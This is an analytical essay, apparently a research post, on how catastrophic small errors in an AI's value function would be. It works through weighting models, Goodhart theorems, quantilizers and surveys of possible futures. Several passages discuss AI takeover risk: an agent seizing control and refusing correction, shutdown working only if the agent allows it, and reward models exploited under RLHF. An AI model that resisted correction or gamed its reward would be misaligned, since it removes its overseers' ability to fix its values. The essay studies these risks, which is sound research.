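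McClelland calculates the loss for two attributes, *x* and *y*, when the best available options satisfy *x*² + *y*² = 1. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the best option has *x* = 0.95 and *y* = 0.32. Someone using equal weights would choose 0.71 of each and get 90% of the best option's value, while someone who reversed the weights would get 60%.

Equal weights account for only about 12% of the variation in true value along this frontier, so they would be nearly useless for prediction. They still lead to a fairly good choice, because the option that scores highest under them isn't far from the best one. McClelland is right to warn about the predictive failure, but it greatly overstates the loss to someone who needs only one good option.

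Losses are larger when the frontier is almost a straight line, so that giving up a fixed amount of one attribute always gains about the same amount of the other. If the exponent is 1.1 instead of 2 and the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, equal weights lose 11%. With other true weights, they can lose as much as 47%. When the exponent is 8, one option is excellent on both attributes, and equal weights never lose more than about 8%. Similarly, in the allocation model, losses from reweighting grow as *r* rises from 0 to 0.8.

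McClelland also compares equal weights with ignoring the less important attribute, which amounts to deleting it. On the circular frontier, ignoring it is better than using equal weights whenever the larger true weight is above 0.71. With true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a person who ignores the second attribute keeps 95% of the value, more than a person who weights the two equally. Leaving one out isn't especially dangerous here because neither attribute is essential.

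In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition, and policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh its effectiveness against the risk of injury. The researchers Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights, and everyone accepted the resulting choice. Dawes presents this as a success. McClelland went back to the expert ratings of 80 bullets and found that only three could rank first under a weighted sum, whatever the weights.

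If the true weight for effectiveness was 0.7, the best bullet scored 0.70 and the one that equal weights selected scored 0.45, so the policymakers would have unknowingly lost 35% of the attainable value. If the true weight was 0.55, equal weights would still have missed the best bullet, but the loss would have been only 2%. The loss is small because two options are almost equally good near the weight at which one overtakes the other. In a case like this, a slight error in the weights can therefore change the choice, but a large loss requires a larger error.

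People may not need precise weights if they can rank the attributes by importance. McClelland describes a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes, for which an automobile club had already chosen weights. Equal weights selected a car that scored 59 by the club's standards, while the best car scored 68. Weights based only on the attributes' order of importance selected the best car. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* compares three formulas for turning such an order into weights and finds all three surprisingly good at identifying the best option.

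The most accurate of those formulas, called rank order centroid weights, averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. For three components, the resulting weights are about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. In the example of pleasure, friendship and novelty, an agent that knew only their order of importance and used these weights would keep 96% of the attainable value.

The effect of omitting attributes is harder to assess from this literature. Stewart (1996) included missing criteria among the imperfections in a simulation of choices along a frontier. *Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models* (1996) combined missing attributes with errors in people's answers about their preferences, and found that the quality of the predictions depended on how the analyst elicited those answers. The harm from an omission may therefore depend on the method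 used to estimate the remaining weights.

Stewart's simulated decision makers also add up their criteria. If no criterion can count against an option, forgetting one can't lose more value than it could have contributed, so a criterion with a small weight is safe to forget.

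## When is a slight, continuous change catastrophic?

Slightly wrong weights did little damage in most of the models so far. But the general argument for fragility applies to any small difference between two value functions, not just a difference in weights. It relies on what happens when an optimizer moves far beyond the cases in which the two functions agree.

### The argument from extreme outcomes

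Carlsmith reconstructs the argument from extremal Goodhart roughly as follows, where *V* is the true value function and *W* the perturbed one.

1. *V* and *W* are correlated within a limited range of outcomes. If one of them gives an outcome a high score, the other usually does too.
2. A powerful optimizer searches a much larger space of outcomes, and searches it much harder.
3. In that larger space, the correlation breaks down. The fact that *W* gives an outcome its highest score is then no evidence about the score from *V*.
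4. We should therefore expect the optimizer's choice to be about as good, by *V*, as an outcome picked at random from the whole space.
5. A random outcome is worth almost nothing, because most ways of arranging the matter in the universe contain nothing that people care about.

The breakdown of correlation is the step that needs support. Carlsmith says we would need to know much more about when and why it happens.

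Some support comes from the way people acquire their values. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, a passenger can take any line, because they all follow the same route. Further on, the red line ends in Richmond and the green line in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, nearly every moral theory approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor, because people built the theories to fit such cases. The theories need not agree about cases that nobody has encountered.

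But a very different outcome need not be a much worse one, as with the swap between music and mathematics. Richmond and Warm Springs can be far apart and both be pleasant places to live.

The correlation can also break down harmlessly. Suppose a university admits the applicants with the best exam results. Among the students it admits, exam results may barely predict who will do best, but the group can still be much stronger than a random sample of applicants. If *V* and *W* stop agreeing only among outcomes that are already excellent, we should expect the optimizer to produce a random excellent outcome. The argument therefore requires a stronger claim, that *W* peaks where *V* is low.

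Neth suggests that competition for resources can break the correlation between the features an agent values and those it ignores, because the agent drives the ignored features to their minimum. But an agent that only underweights a feature still has a reason to protect it. In a weighted sum of good things, a small percentage error in the weights can't cause this breakdown, because it keeps *W* close to *V* in every outcome.

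### A tiny average error and one large mistake

Suppose a million possible outcomes have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent scores all of them correctly except for one worthless outcome, which it scores at 2. Its average error is two millionths, and the correlation between its scores and the true values is 0.99998. A full optimizer with these scores still picks the worthless outcome, because nothing else scores above 1. An agent that picks at random from its top 1%, which contains 10,000 outcomes, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the worthless one.

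A correlation measured across all outcomes is therefore little guide to the one an optimizer will choose. The largest error is what matters, because if no outcome's value is misjudged by more than a given amount, the optimizer's choice can be worse than the best outcome by at most twice that amount.

Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this example. In their setup, developers can guarantee that an agent's value function disagrees with the human one on at most a certain share of outcomes. Both functions score a finite number of outcomes from 0 to 1. If the human function gives no outcome a perfect score, a guarantee that allows even one disagreement will still permit some value function that leads to the worst outcome.

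In their example, an agent controls a railway junction with two switches and so four possible settings. People give 0.9 to the setting that lets two trains go straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the settings that divert one of them, and 0 to the setting that makes them crash. The agent agrees about the first three but gives the crash a 1. One disagreement out of four is a high error rate, but a junction with ten switches would have 1,024 settings, so a single mistake would be an error rate of less than 0.1%.

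People are safer if they regard many outcomes as perfect. The agent is then certain to choose a terrible outcome only if it underrates every perfect outcome as well as overrating the terrible one. If a thousand of our million outcomes were perfect, this would take 1,001 mistakes. If the agent only overrated the terrible outcome, that outcome would tie with the thousand perfect ones, and an agent that broke ties at random would choose it about once in a thousand tries. This protection depends on the scale having a maximum, because an agent that could score the terrible outcome at 2, above the perfect ones, would still choose it every time.

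For a continuous world, Cross and colleagues allow the two value functions to differ slightly on most outcomes and by a lot on a small share of them. However strict the developers make both limits, some value function stays within them and still leads to the worst outcome. The proof adds a thin spike to the human value function at the outcome people like least. A change in weights wouldn't produce such a spike, because it alters the scores of all outcomes rich in the same component.

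The spike may be more than a mathematical curiosity, even though Cross and colleagues don't consider it natural, because a mistake can cover a wide range of circumstances and still affect a tiny share of outcomes. Suppose outcomes vary along 20 independent dimensions, and an agent overrates everything in a region that spans half the range of each. That region contains only about one outcome in a million, so someone who tested the agent on 10,000 random outcomes would have about a 1% chance of finding the mistake.

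Developers could instead require the error to be small in every outcome. *V* and *W* would then have to stay close even at the spike, which would rule out the worst value functions. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, accepts this but gives a reason to doubt that anyone could guarantee such a small error everywhere. The largest error depends on the whole space of outcomes, and a change in one small corner can alter it drastically. With 20 dimensions, checking every combination of just ten settings per dimension would take 10²⁰ tests.

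### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Most errors are less tidy than a single spike. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors that can occur in every outcome, so that

*W* = *V* + *X*

where *X* is the error. One of their models of optimization keeps only the outcomes that *W* scores above some threshold and then raises the threshold. Whether this helps depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

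An error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Personal wealth has a heavy tail, so if two people have a combined wealth of ten billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Adult height has a light tail, so two people with a combined height of more than four metres are probably both tall. When errors have much heavier tails than the true values, an outcome's enormous score is almost always due to an enormous error.

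Kwa and colleagues prove that under such errors, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected outcomes back to the average of all outcomes. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true value, and that the true value has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. The error must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail.

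If the error's tail is light enough, the average true value of the selected outcomes instead rises without limit. Error and true value must again be independent, and true value must have a finite average but no maximum. The error's tail must also thin out so fast that, for large *t*, hardly any errors larger than *t* are also larger than *t* + 1. Errors that follow a bell curve meet this condition.

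We can calculate how much the tail matters by comparing two agents. True value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One agent's scoring errors also follow a bell curve. The other's have a heavy tail, in which the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³ for every *x* above 1. Both agents' errors have a variance of 0.75, so each agent's scores have a correlation of 0.76 with the true values.

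| Outcomes the agent chooses from | Average true value with no errors | With bell-curve errors | With heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.01 | 0.74 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.55 | 0.31 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 2.99 | 0.14 |
| Top millionth | 4.95 | 3.74 | 0.03 |

The agent with bell-curve errors and the one with heavy-tailed errors do about equally well when they choose from their top 10%. The first keeps 76% of the possible improvement however selective it becomes, while the second does worse as it gets more selective and has lost almost all the improvement by the top millionth. Agents with the same correlation in ordinary cases can therefore get either good or useless results at the extremes. Exponential errors fall in between. If their average size were 1, the true value of the selected outcomes would level off at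 1.

"Catastrophic" has a milder meaning here than in the one-tenth standard. An agent with heavy-tailed errors does no better than one that picks at random. If the average outcome has half of the best possible value, as in the example with a million outcomes, the agent still gets half of that value. It loses everything only if random outcomes are worthless, which is plausible when the outcomes are arrangements of matter but not when the agent is choosing among ordinary plans.

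Kwa and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score highly on a reward learned from people's ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalty may not help if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail. A new model can then behave like the original almost all the time but very occasionally produce an answer with an extremely high reward. Its average reward can be arbitrarily high and its divergence from the original arbitrarily small, even though its answers are no more useful than before.

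This proves that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no maximum, relaxing the penalty enough makes the best model under it as useful as we like.

They also examined two open-source reward models. The rewards for 30,000 random strings of text and for 16,000 strings written by a language model looked mostly light-tailed, though one set of results was ambiguous. Even a deliberate search for extreme rewards found little to exploit. Using the highest-reward string it found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, while causing a large divergence from the original model. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but the experiment measured only the rewards.

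The reassuring theorems assume that error is independent of true value, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues say "seems to be violated in practice". *Catastrophic Goodhart* is about what statisticians would call selection on a noisy measurement, where the top scorers are partly lucky. According to the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, independent errors can't drive true value below its average, however far optimization goes. Competition for resources can push it below average, but then the error isn't independent of value. A machine that overrates molecular smiley faces makes its largest errors on worthless outcomes, so light-tailed errors would be little reassurance.

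### Choosing from the top 1%

Both the heavy-tailed agent and the agent with a single mistake do well as long as they don't optimize too hard. The table shows what happens in the million-outcome example when the agent chooses at random from a longer or shorter list of its favourites.

| Number of outcomes on the agent's list | Chance of choosing the worthless outcome | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
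| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.998 |
| 10,000 (the top 1%) | 0.01% | 0.995 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |

The best list has about 1,400 outcomes. A shorter list makes the mistake more likely, and a longer one includes too many mediocre outcomes. Near the best length, the agent keeps more than 99.8% of the value, while a full optimizer with the same scores keeps none.

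Choosing from the top 1% makes any particular outcome at most 100 times as likely as a random choice would. The average error in what the agent chooses is therefore at most 100 times the average error across all outcomes, or two in 10,000 here. Developers of such an agent need to know only that the average error across all outcomes is small, and they can estimate it by testing a random sample. Cross and colleagues recommend such quantilizers instead of relying only on tests before an AI system goes into use.

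But a random choice from the top 1% works only if the top 1% is good. If only ten of the million outcomes were worth anything, the agent would choose a worthless one at least 99.9% of the time. An agent that started with random arrangements of matter would have the same problem. The agent should instead start with something like the plans competent people might propose, which limits how far it can improve on them.

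The size of the possible harm also matters. Suppose the misjudged outcome has a true value of −100,000 instead of zero, perhaps because it contains enormous suffering. A one in 10,000 chance of choosing it lowers the expected value by 10, far more than the 1 point available from the best outcome. Even if the outcome is merely worthless, an agent that makes 10,000 independent choices has a 63% chance of picking it at least once. If picking it once is irreversible and prevents any further choices, choosing from the top 1% only delays the loss.

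### Correcting values before they become permanent

People can also let an agent optimize hard for the best available approximation to their values and switch it off when true value begins to fall. They then improve the approximation and start again. Neth calls this "chill optimization". People need to notice whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it exactly.

The Boltzmann optimizer shifts probability towards high-scoring outcomes as its power grows. The table applies it to the same million outcomes and the same mistake to show how much time they might have.

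| Optimizing power | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 0.02 |

People who stopped the agent at a power of 10 would still be much better off than when they started. If its power rose from 8 to 15 before anyone reacted, they would lose nearly everything. Because their situation had improved up to a power of 8, they would have had good reason to let the agent continue. Cross and colleagues fear this kind of runaway, which could come without warning even if people were watching for signs of trouble.

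Neth points out other difficulties. The harm may be delayed, so the agent has done the damage before anyone can see it. Things may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a natural disaster, and people might then switch off a system that was helping. They can also switch the agent off only if it lets them.

Grace's argument about correction is broader and doesn't need a switch. Companies, political movements and individuals already pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and laws and social pressure push back. Imperfect AI systems might join this contest without ending it. Grace considers it an empirical question whether correction can keep up with AI's growing influence, and says the answer isn't obviously bad.

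An agent that took control of everything early could refuse new values, as the maker of titanium cubes does, and people would be left with whatever errors they hadn't yet corrected. They would probably have corrected the errors that show up in daily use, but would be less likely to have found a mistake about outcomes that only a very powerful agent can reach.

How much harm an early takeover does depends on which errors remain. In the product form of the allocation model with equal weights, suppose half of an agent's weights are 50% too high and the other half 50% too low. An immediate takeover locks in a 13% loss. If people halve the errors every year, a takeover after three years locks in a 0.2% loss. Neither loss is catastrophic. But if the agent overrates one worthless outcome that it will soon be able to reach, a takeover before anyone notices the error destroys all value. Similarly,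 Grace agrees that imperfect values would be a big problem in a sudden takeover, but not that they would obviously destroy all value.

Some AI systems might keep accepting correction even when they had enough power to refuse it, a property alignment researchers call corrigibility. But Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that agents have an incentive to take control whatever their goals, so a system whose values differ from ours would have to be corrigible despite that incentive.

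### Do other people's ideal futures look worthless?

Carlsmith proposes a test that involves only humans. No two people have exactly the same values, so if any slight difference were catastrophic, everyone should regard everyone else's ideal future as nearly worthless. A person's ideal future here is the one they would create after working their values into a consistent system and gaining control of the universe.

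Suppose two people care about pleasure, friendship and novelty in the product form of the allocation model. One has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Each would get about 92% of the attainable value from the other's ideal future. Although their priorities differ, either could safely let the other decide.

The result changes if one of them doesn't value novelty at all, and it then depends on which of them is in charge. If the person who is indifferent to novelty decides, they divide everything between pleasure and friendship in the ratio 5 to 3, and the person with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets nothing from that future. If the other person decides, the one who is indifferent to novelty still gets 80% of the attainable value, because only the fifth of the resources spent on novelty is wasted for them.

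Carlsmith's own example is classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. They often think alike and read the same blogs. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty. This is also a disagreement about whether to include a component, and it is just as lopsided, because an empty universe contains nothing a classical utilitarian wants, while a strict negative utilitarian has no complaint about bliss if nobody suffers.

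Self-interest creates another kind of conflict. If Bob wants good things only for Bob, and Sally wants them only for Sally, their values have the same structure and differ only in whose name they contain. Yet each would get nothing from a future designed for the other. Few people are this selfish, but most care more about their own family and community than about strangers.

A defender of the argument could again reply that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith finds this hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view of AI. Yudkowsky thinks reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its values, since many different sets of values are consistent. If so, reflection could also lead two people to different values. Nate Soares expects the first AI minds to be a mess of interconnected parts, whose final goals depend on exactly how they resolve their internal tensions. Carlsmith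 thinks this describes people too. Unlike AI systems, people have similar bodies, genes and ways of growing up, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make their values converge.

Another reply is that many human wants are easy to satisfy. Suppose that two people each want one galaxy and have no use for a second. In a universe of a billion galaxies, whichever of them is in charge can give the other everything they want with a billionth of the resources, but this requires caring about the other at least slightly. If the other person always wanted more galaxies, one galaxy would give them only a billionth of what they hoped for. Carlsmith asks whether developers could give AI systems wants that limited resources would fully satisfy.

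Or someone could accept the conclusion that people are like paperclip maximizers to one another. They would then have to regard themselves as the only safe ruler of the universe. Carlsmith rejects this and thinks many people would create futures far better than a universe of paperclips. If he is right, the argument from extreme outcomes does not hold in every case, because some differences in values do not lead to catastrophe even under extreme optimization. AI systems could still differ from people in more dangerous ways than people differ from each other.

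A weakness of the test is that nobody has ever seen another person's ideal future. We judge our friends' values by how they behave in ordinary life, where most moral views agree. Someone who trusts a friend with the universe may be making the mistake the argument warns about.

Carlsmith would rather not rely much on judgments about who would make a good dictator. People have never shared a single value function, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and limited power prevent anyone from optimizing everything. On this view, much of the danger comes from concentrated power rather than small differences in values. Dividing power among many AI systems might not help, though. If one wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, people may care as little for the resulting future as for a universe of paperclips. Those who want something better need enough power to protect it.

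A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay was less worried about sharing the world with agents who have other values. If adding such agents always made things worse for those already there, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone alive. The reader doubted that a person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of the power. Adding many AI systems might likewise leave people no worse off, unless the systems were warlike, stayed outside human society or formed a natural alliance against people.

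## What share of changes is catastrophic under each model?

Some slight differences in values are ruinous once an optimizer acts on them, and others do almost no harm. To say that most of them are ruinous, we need a probability distribution over changes. We can't get one from Yudkowsky's three fatal omissions, since three components are 30% of a list of ten and 0.3% of a list of a thousand. Even a complete list of fatal changes wouldn't show how often each one happens. We can start with simple distributions and see how much the share of ruinous changes depends on which one we choose.

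### Random deletions

If a value function has *n* components, of which *k* are essential, deleting one at random is catastrophic with probability *k*/*n*. With 20 essential components out of 100, the probability is 20%.

This number depends on how we write the list. If we divide each of the 80 inessential components into ten narrower ones, the list has 820 entries and the share falls to 2.4%, although nobody's values have changed.

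A more realistic agent might miss several components or none. If it misses each essential component independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them survive is

(1 − *p*)^*k*

| Essential components | All survive if *p* = 0.1% | All survive if *p* = 1% | All survive if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.7% | 97% | 86% |
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |

With 20 essential components and *p* = 5%, agents get 19 of them right on average, yet 64% of agents are catastrophic. Splitting up the inessential components no longer changes the catastrophic share, because they don't appear in the formula. If consciousness is the only essential component, the share is *p*.

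The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, which raises the catastrophic share. Suppose instead that one gap in the training data makes an agent miss all 20 essential components, and that 5% of agents have this gap. Each component is still missing in 5% of agents, but the catastrophic share is 5% instead of 64%.

### Random weights

In the reweighting model, the agent keeps every component but multiplies each weight by a random factor. The factor is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*, called the spread. Doubling a weight is as likely as halving it, and about two-thirds of the weights are within a factor of *e*^*s* of their true values.

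In the product form of the allocation model with equal true weights, the share of value kept is the geometric mean of these random factors divided by their ordinary average. With many components, the geometric mean approaches 1 and the average approaches *e*^(*s*²/2), so

Share of value kept ≈ *e*^(−*s*²/2)

| Spread *s* | Typical error in a weight | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1-fold | 0.5% |
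| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 12% |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 39% |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 86% |
| 2.15 | 8.6-fold | 90% |

The loss becomes catastrophic at a spread of about 2.15. At that spread, weights are typically wrong by a factor of more than eight, which few people would call a slight change.

With tens of thousands of components, the random changes average out, so nearly every agent with the same spread loses nearly the same amount. The catastrophic share is then close to zero at *s* = 2 and close to 100% at *s* = 2.3. With fewer components, agents differ more and usually lose less. With two components, the median loss at *s* = 2 is 33%, but about 3% of agents lose more than 90% of the value.

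These results depend largely on the fact that the log-normal distribution never takes a weight to zero. Suppose instead that there are 20 equal components, each with a weight of 0.05, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.025. The typical error is still about half of the weight, as in the log-normal case with *s* = 0.5. But each weight now has a 2.3% chance of being zero or below, in which case the agent spends nothing on that component. About 37% of agents lose at least one of the 20 components, and in the product form all of those agents are catastrophic. Under the log-normal distribution, practically none are. Developers who knew only the size of the typical error couldn't tell which distribution the errors followed.

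### What depends on the product form?

The formula for independent omissions holds regardless of how the components combine, as long as we know which ones are essential. In the product form, every component is essential.

The result for weights changes more gradually. In the general form of the allocation model, where *r* measures how easily components replace one another, a large number of equal components gives

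Share of value kept ≈ *e*^(−*s*²/(2(1 − *r*)))

| *r* | Share of single deletions that are catastrophic, with 100 equal components | Typical error at which wrong weights become catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 21-fold |
| 0 (the product) | 100% | 8.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0% | 4.6-fold |

At *r* = 0.5, an agent would have to miss more than nine-tenths of the components to lose more than nine-tenths of the value. The figures in the last column of the table assume a very long list of components. With only ten components, no set of weights can be catastrophic at *r* = 0.5, because even an agent that puts all its resources into one component keeps a tenth of the value.

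The shares are different again when the agent is wrong about a single outcome. Suppose the true values of the million outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent scores one random outcome at 2. It will pick that outcome, which has a 10% chance of being worth less than a tenth of the best one. If only ten of the million outcomes were worth anything, the catastrophic share would be 99.999%. Underrating a random outcome would almost never do any harm.

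### Value as a product of many factors

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate how rare good outcomes are among possible futures rather than among value functions. They ask what fraction of the futures in which humanity survives would achieve most of what was possible, weighting each future by how likely it would be if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best overall outcome.

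Their scale sets near-term extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is mostly great if it scores above 0.5, meaning it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a moral view fussy if it makes mostly-great futures very unlikely, for example less than 1%, and easygoing if it makes them common.

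Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the case for fussiness isn't obvious. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, all free and happy, with no war and very little suffering. Most people would choose that future for certain over a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill share this intuition but conclude that it is mistaken, because such a future could contain a serious flaw that its inhabitants never notice.

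For example, a future society might own digital minds as property when they deserve rights, or give them the vote and lose what was distinctive about human values. It might pursue only blissful experiences when knowledge and friendship also matter, or use resources for knowledge and friendship when only experience matters. It might have too few people or too many. On most of these issues, no choice looks good from every reasonable moral perspective.

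To represent this, they treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1, so one bad score can outweigh many good ones. In one example, six factors average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one of them is 0.03. They compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe chronic pain.

They then draw each factor independently, with every score between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures fall below 0.034. We can calculate the catastrophic share from the same assumptions by measuring each future against a perfect score of 1.

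| Number of factors | Average value | Share of futures worth less than a tenth of a perfect one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.1% | More than 99.9% |

With five factors, the 99.99th percentile is about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures are worth more than half of that, so the view would count as fussy by the 1% standard.

The result depends heavily on how the scores are distributed. If every score fell between 0.8 and 1, no future with five or ten factors could be catastrophic, but nearly all futures with 100 factors would be.

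The 92% catastrophic share also depends on using the product itself as the measure of value. The allocation model uses exponents that sum to 1, which here would mean taking the fifth root of the product. The fifth root ranks every future in the same order, but it lowers the catastrophic share to 1%. The two measures differ in how they value gambles. By the product, a future that scores 0.5 on all five factors is as good as a 3% chance of perfection with extinction otherwise, and by the fifth root it is as good as a 50% chance. People who agree about which futures are better can therefore disagree about whether most of them are catastrophic.

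The toy model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because none of its factors can be negative. Moorhouse says in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the series set such futures aside to keep its argument focused, and that he doesn't consider them very unlikely.

None of these percentages is a share of perturbed value functions. In the toy model, nobody is steering the future towards the best outcome, while the fragility thesis concerns an optimizer that steers very hard towards almost the right one. Such an optimizer's score on each factor would not be drawn at random. But the list of possible flaws still helps in thinking about perturbations, because an agent with nearly human values could be wrong about any of those issues.

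### Which moral views make good futures rare?

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for fussiness without relying on the product model. Some moral views, such as total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, treat value as unlimited and proportional to the resources that go to good uses. People could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal civilization confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

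Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value per unit of resources to have a heavy tail, meaning that a few uses are far better than all the rest. Suppose there are a million possible uses, and the chance that one of them is worth more than *x* per unit is 1/*x*. On average, only one other use would be at least half as good as the best. If the uses were spread evenly between worthless and best, about half of them would be at least that good.

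A view can be fussy in this way without being fragile. If value is a sum of good things, small percentage errors still lose little value, even when few uses come close to the best, because the agent is searching for those uses. It does badly only if it greatly misjudges some use, perhaps because it is mistaken about which experiences are valuable.

Other views put an upper limit on value, so that adding more good things eventually makes little difference. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, it hardly changes the result. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, so humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total. Over that small range, value is nearly proportional to resources.

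If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, a fairly small civilization might come close to it. Much then depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it applies the same kind of limit to each separately, and that the common-sense utopia, in one star system, gets halfway to the limit for good. By symmetry, one star system of bad things gets halfway to the limit for bad. As *No Easy Eutopia* points out, a civilization spread over 10²² stars would then fail to be mostly great if it used one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things.

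The easygoing views subtract bad things from good ones before applying the limit, so a future can contain a lot of suffering and still be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. On these views, if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled some number of happy galaxies, adding a single utopia around one star would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse (posting as finm), suggested avoiding this problem with a view that multiplies average welfare by a function of population that levels off as the population grows. One more star's worth of happy people would then hardly matter. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem, and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest view of this kind. But MacAskill thought the view would still have to be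 limited to the difference humanity makes, and would probably imply that near-term extinction was good.

### Objections to the product model

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI and the long-term future, replied that extreme fragility undermines the case for trying to improve the future. If value is the product of very many factors, people who fix one will still get many others wrong, and might only raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of its potential to a billionth. He thinks people can gain far more in worlds where better knowledge and bargaining lead them to get most things right, because preventing a disaster there preserves nearly all of the future's potential value.

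MacAskill answered that the objection works for 100 factors but perhaps not for five. In the toy model with five factors, perfecting one raises the average value from 3% to 6%, and perfecting four raises it to 50%. With 100 factors, perfecting one leaves the average far below a trillionth.

Moorhouse added that the future is much better if the factors are correlated, even if no factor improves on average. If all five factors always had the same score, the average value would rise from 3% to 17%, and the catastrophic share would fall from 92% to 63%. This seems to me the most important reply, because a civilization that reasons well about digital minds will probably also reason well about population ethics, and an AI system that has learned one human value accurately may have learned others accurately for the same reason.

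A good future can also be likely even if only a small share of possible futures are good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to building aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but powered flight is common because engineers aim for it. MacAskill likewise says that the probabilities in *No Easy Eutopia* are based on the assumption that people in the future aren't trying to optimize it, and would be very different if people were.

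A future can be catastrophic by the one-tenth standard and still be wonderful. Moorhouse says that a world with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren, and could be far better than the world today. On a view that values every galaxy equally, the common-sense utopia is a catastrophe by this standard. People who call value fragile usually have in mind something much worse, a universe of paperclips.

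### The Dovetail conjecture

Dovetail, a group that does mathematical research on agents, conjectures in *Formalizing the fragility of values* that non-trivial fractions of the approximations to human values that AI systems would actually acquire are catastrophic, and that non-trivial fractions are good. The document is part of a research wiki that Alex Altair was writing alone when it began, according to Altair's *About this wiki*.

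"Non-trivial" has no number attached, so the conjecture would be true whether 5% or 95% of the approximations were catastrophic. It still rules out some of the models above. Independent omissions fit it well, since 20 essential components and *p* = 5% give 64% catastrophic and 36% not. Log-normal weights don't fit with *s* = 0.5, because almost no approximations are catastrophic, or with *s* = 3 and very many components, because almost all are.

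Dovetail expects much of the work on this problem to be purely mathematical. Mathematics can give the share of catastrophic changes for a given distribution, as in the tables here. But the conjecture is about the values real systems would end up with under a plausible amount of optimization. What those values would be and how much optimization is plausible are both empirical questions.

Dovetail (2025) still listed the problem, inviting applicants for a research fellowship to "try to make progress on formalizing the fragility of value". A Dovetail schedule lists Winter Cross and Léo Cymbalista among the fellows giving talks in early 2026, and the theorems they proved with colleagues are the closest later result. These theorems are existence proofs, so they support the idea that the catastrophic fraction is above zero but do not show that it is non-trivial.

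### Why no distribution is privileged

Treating every possible change as equally likely gives different results depending on how we describe the changes. Suppose all we know about an agent's weight for novelty is that it lies between 0.001 and 1. If every weight in that range is equally likely, the chance that it is below 0.01 is 0.9%. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the chance is 33%. Both distributions are ways to represent ignorance about the weight, and the value function gives us no reason to prefer either.

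Random edits to a written specification have the same problem. Suppose that changing any of 100 bytes in a 1,000-byte specification is fatal. A random one-byte edit is then fatal 10% of the time. Adding 9,000 bytes of comments lowers that share to 1% without changing the values the specification describes.

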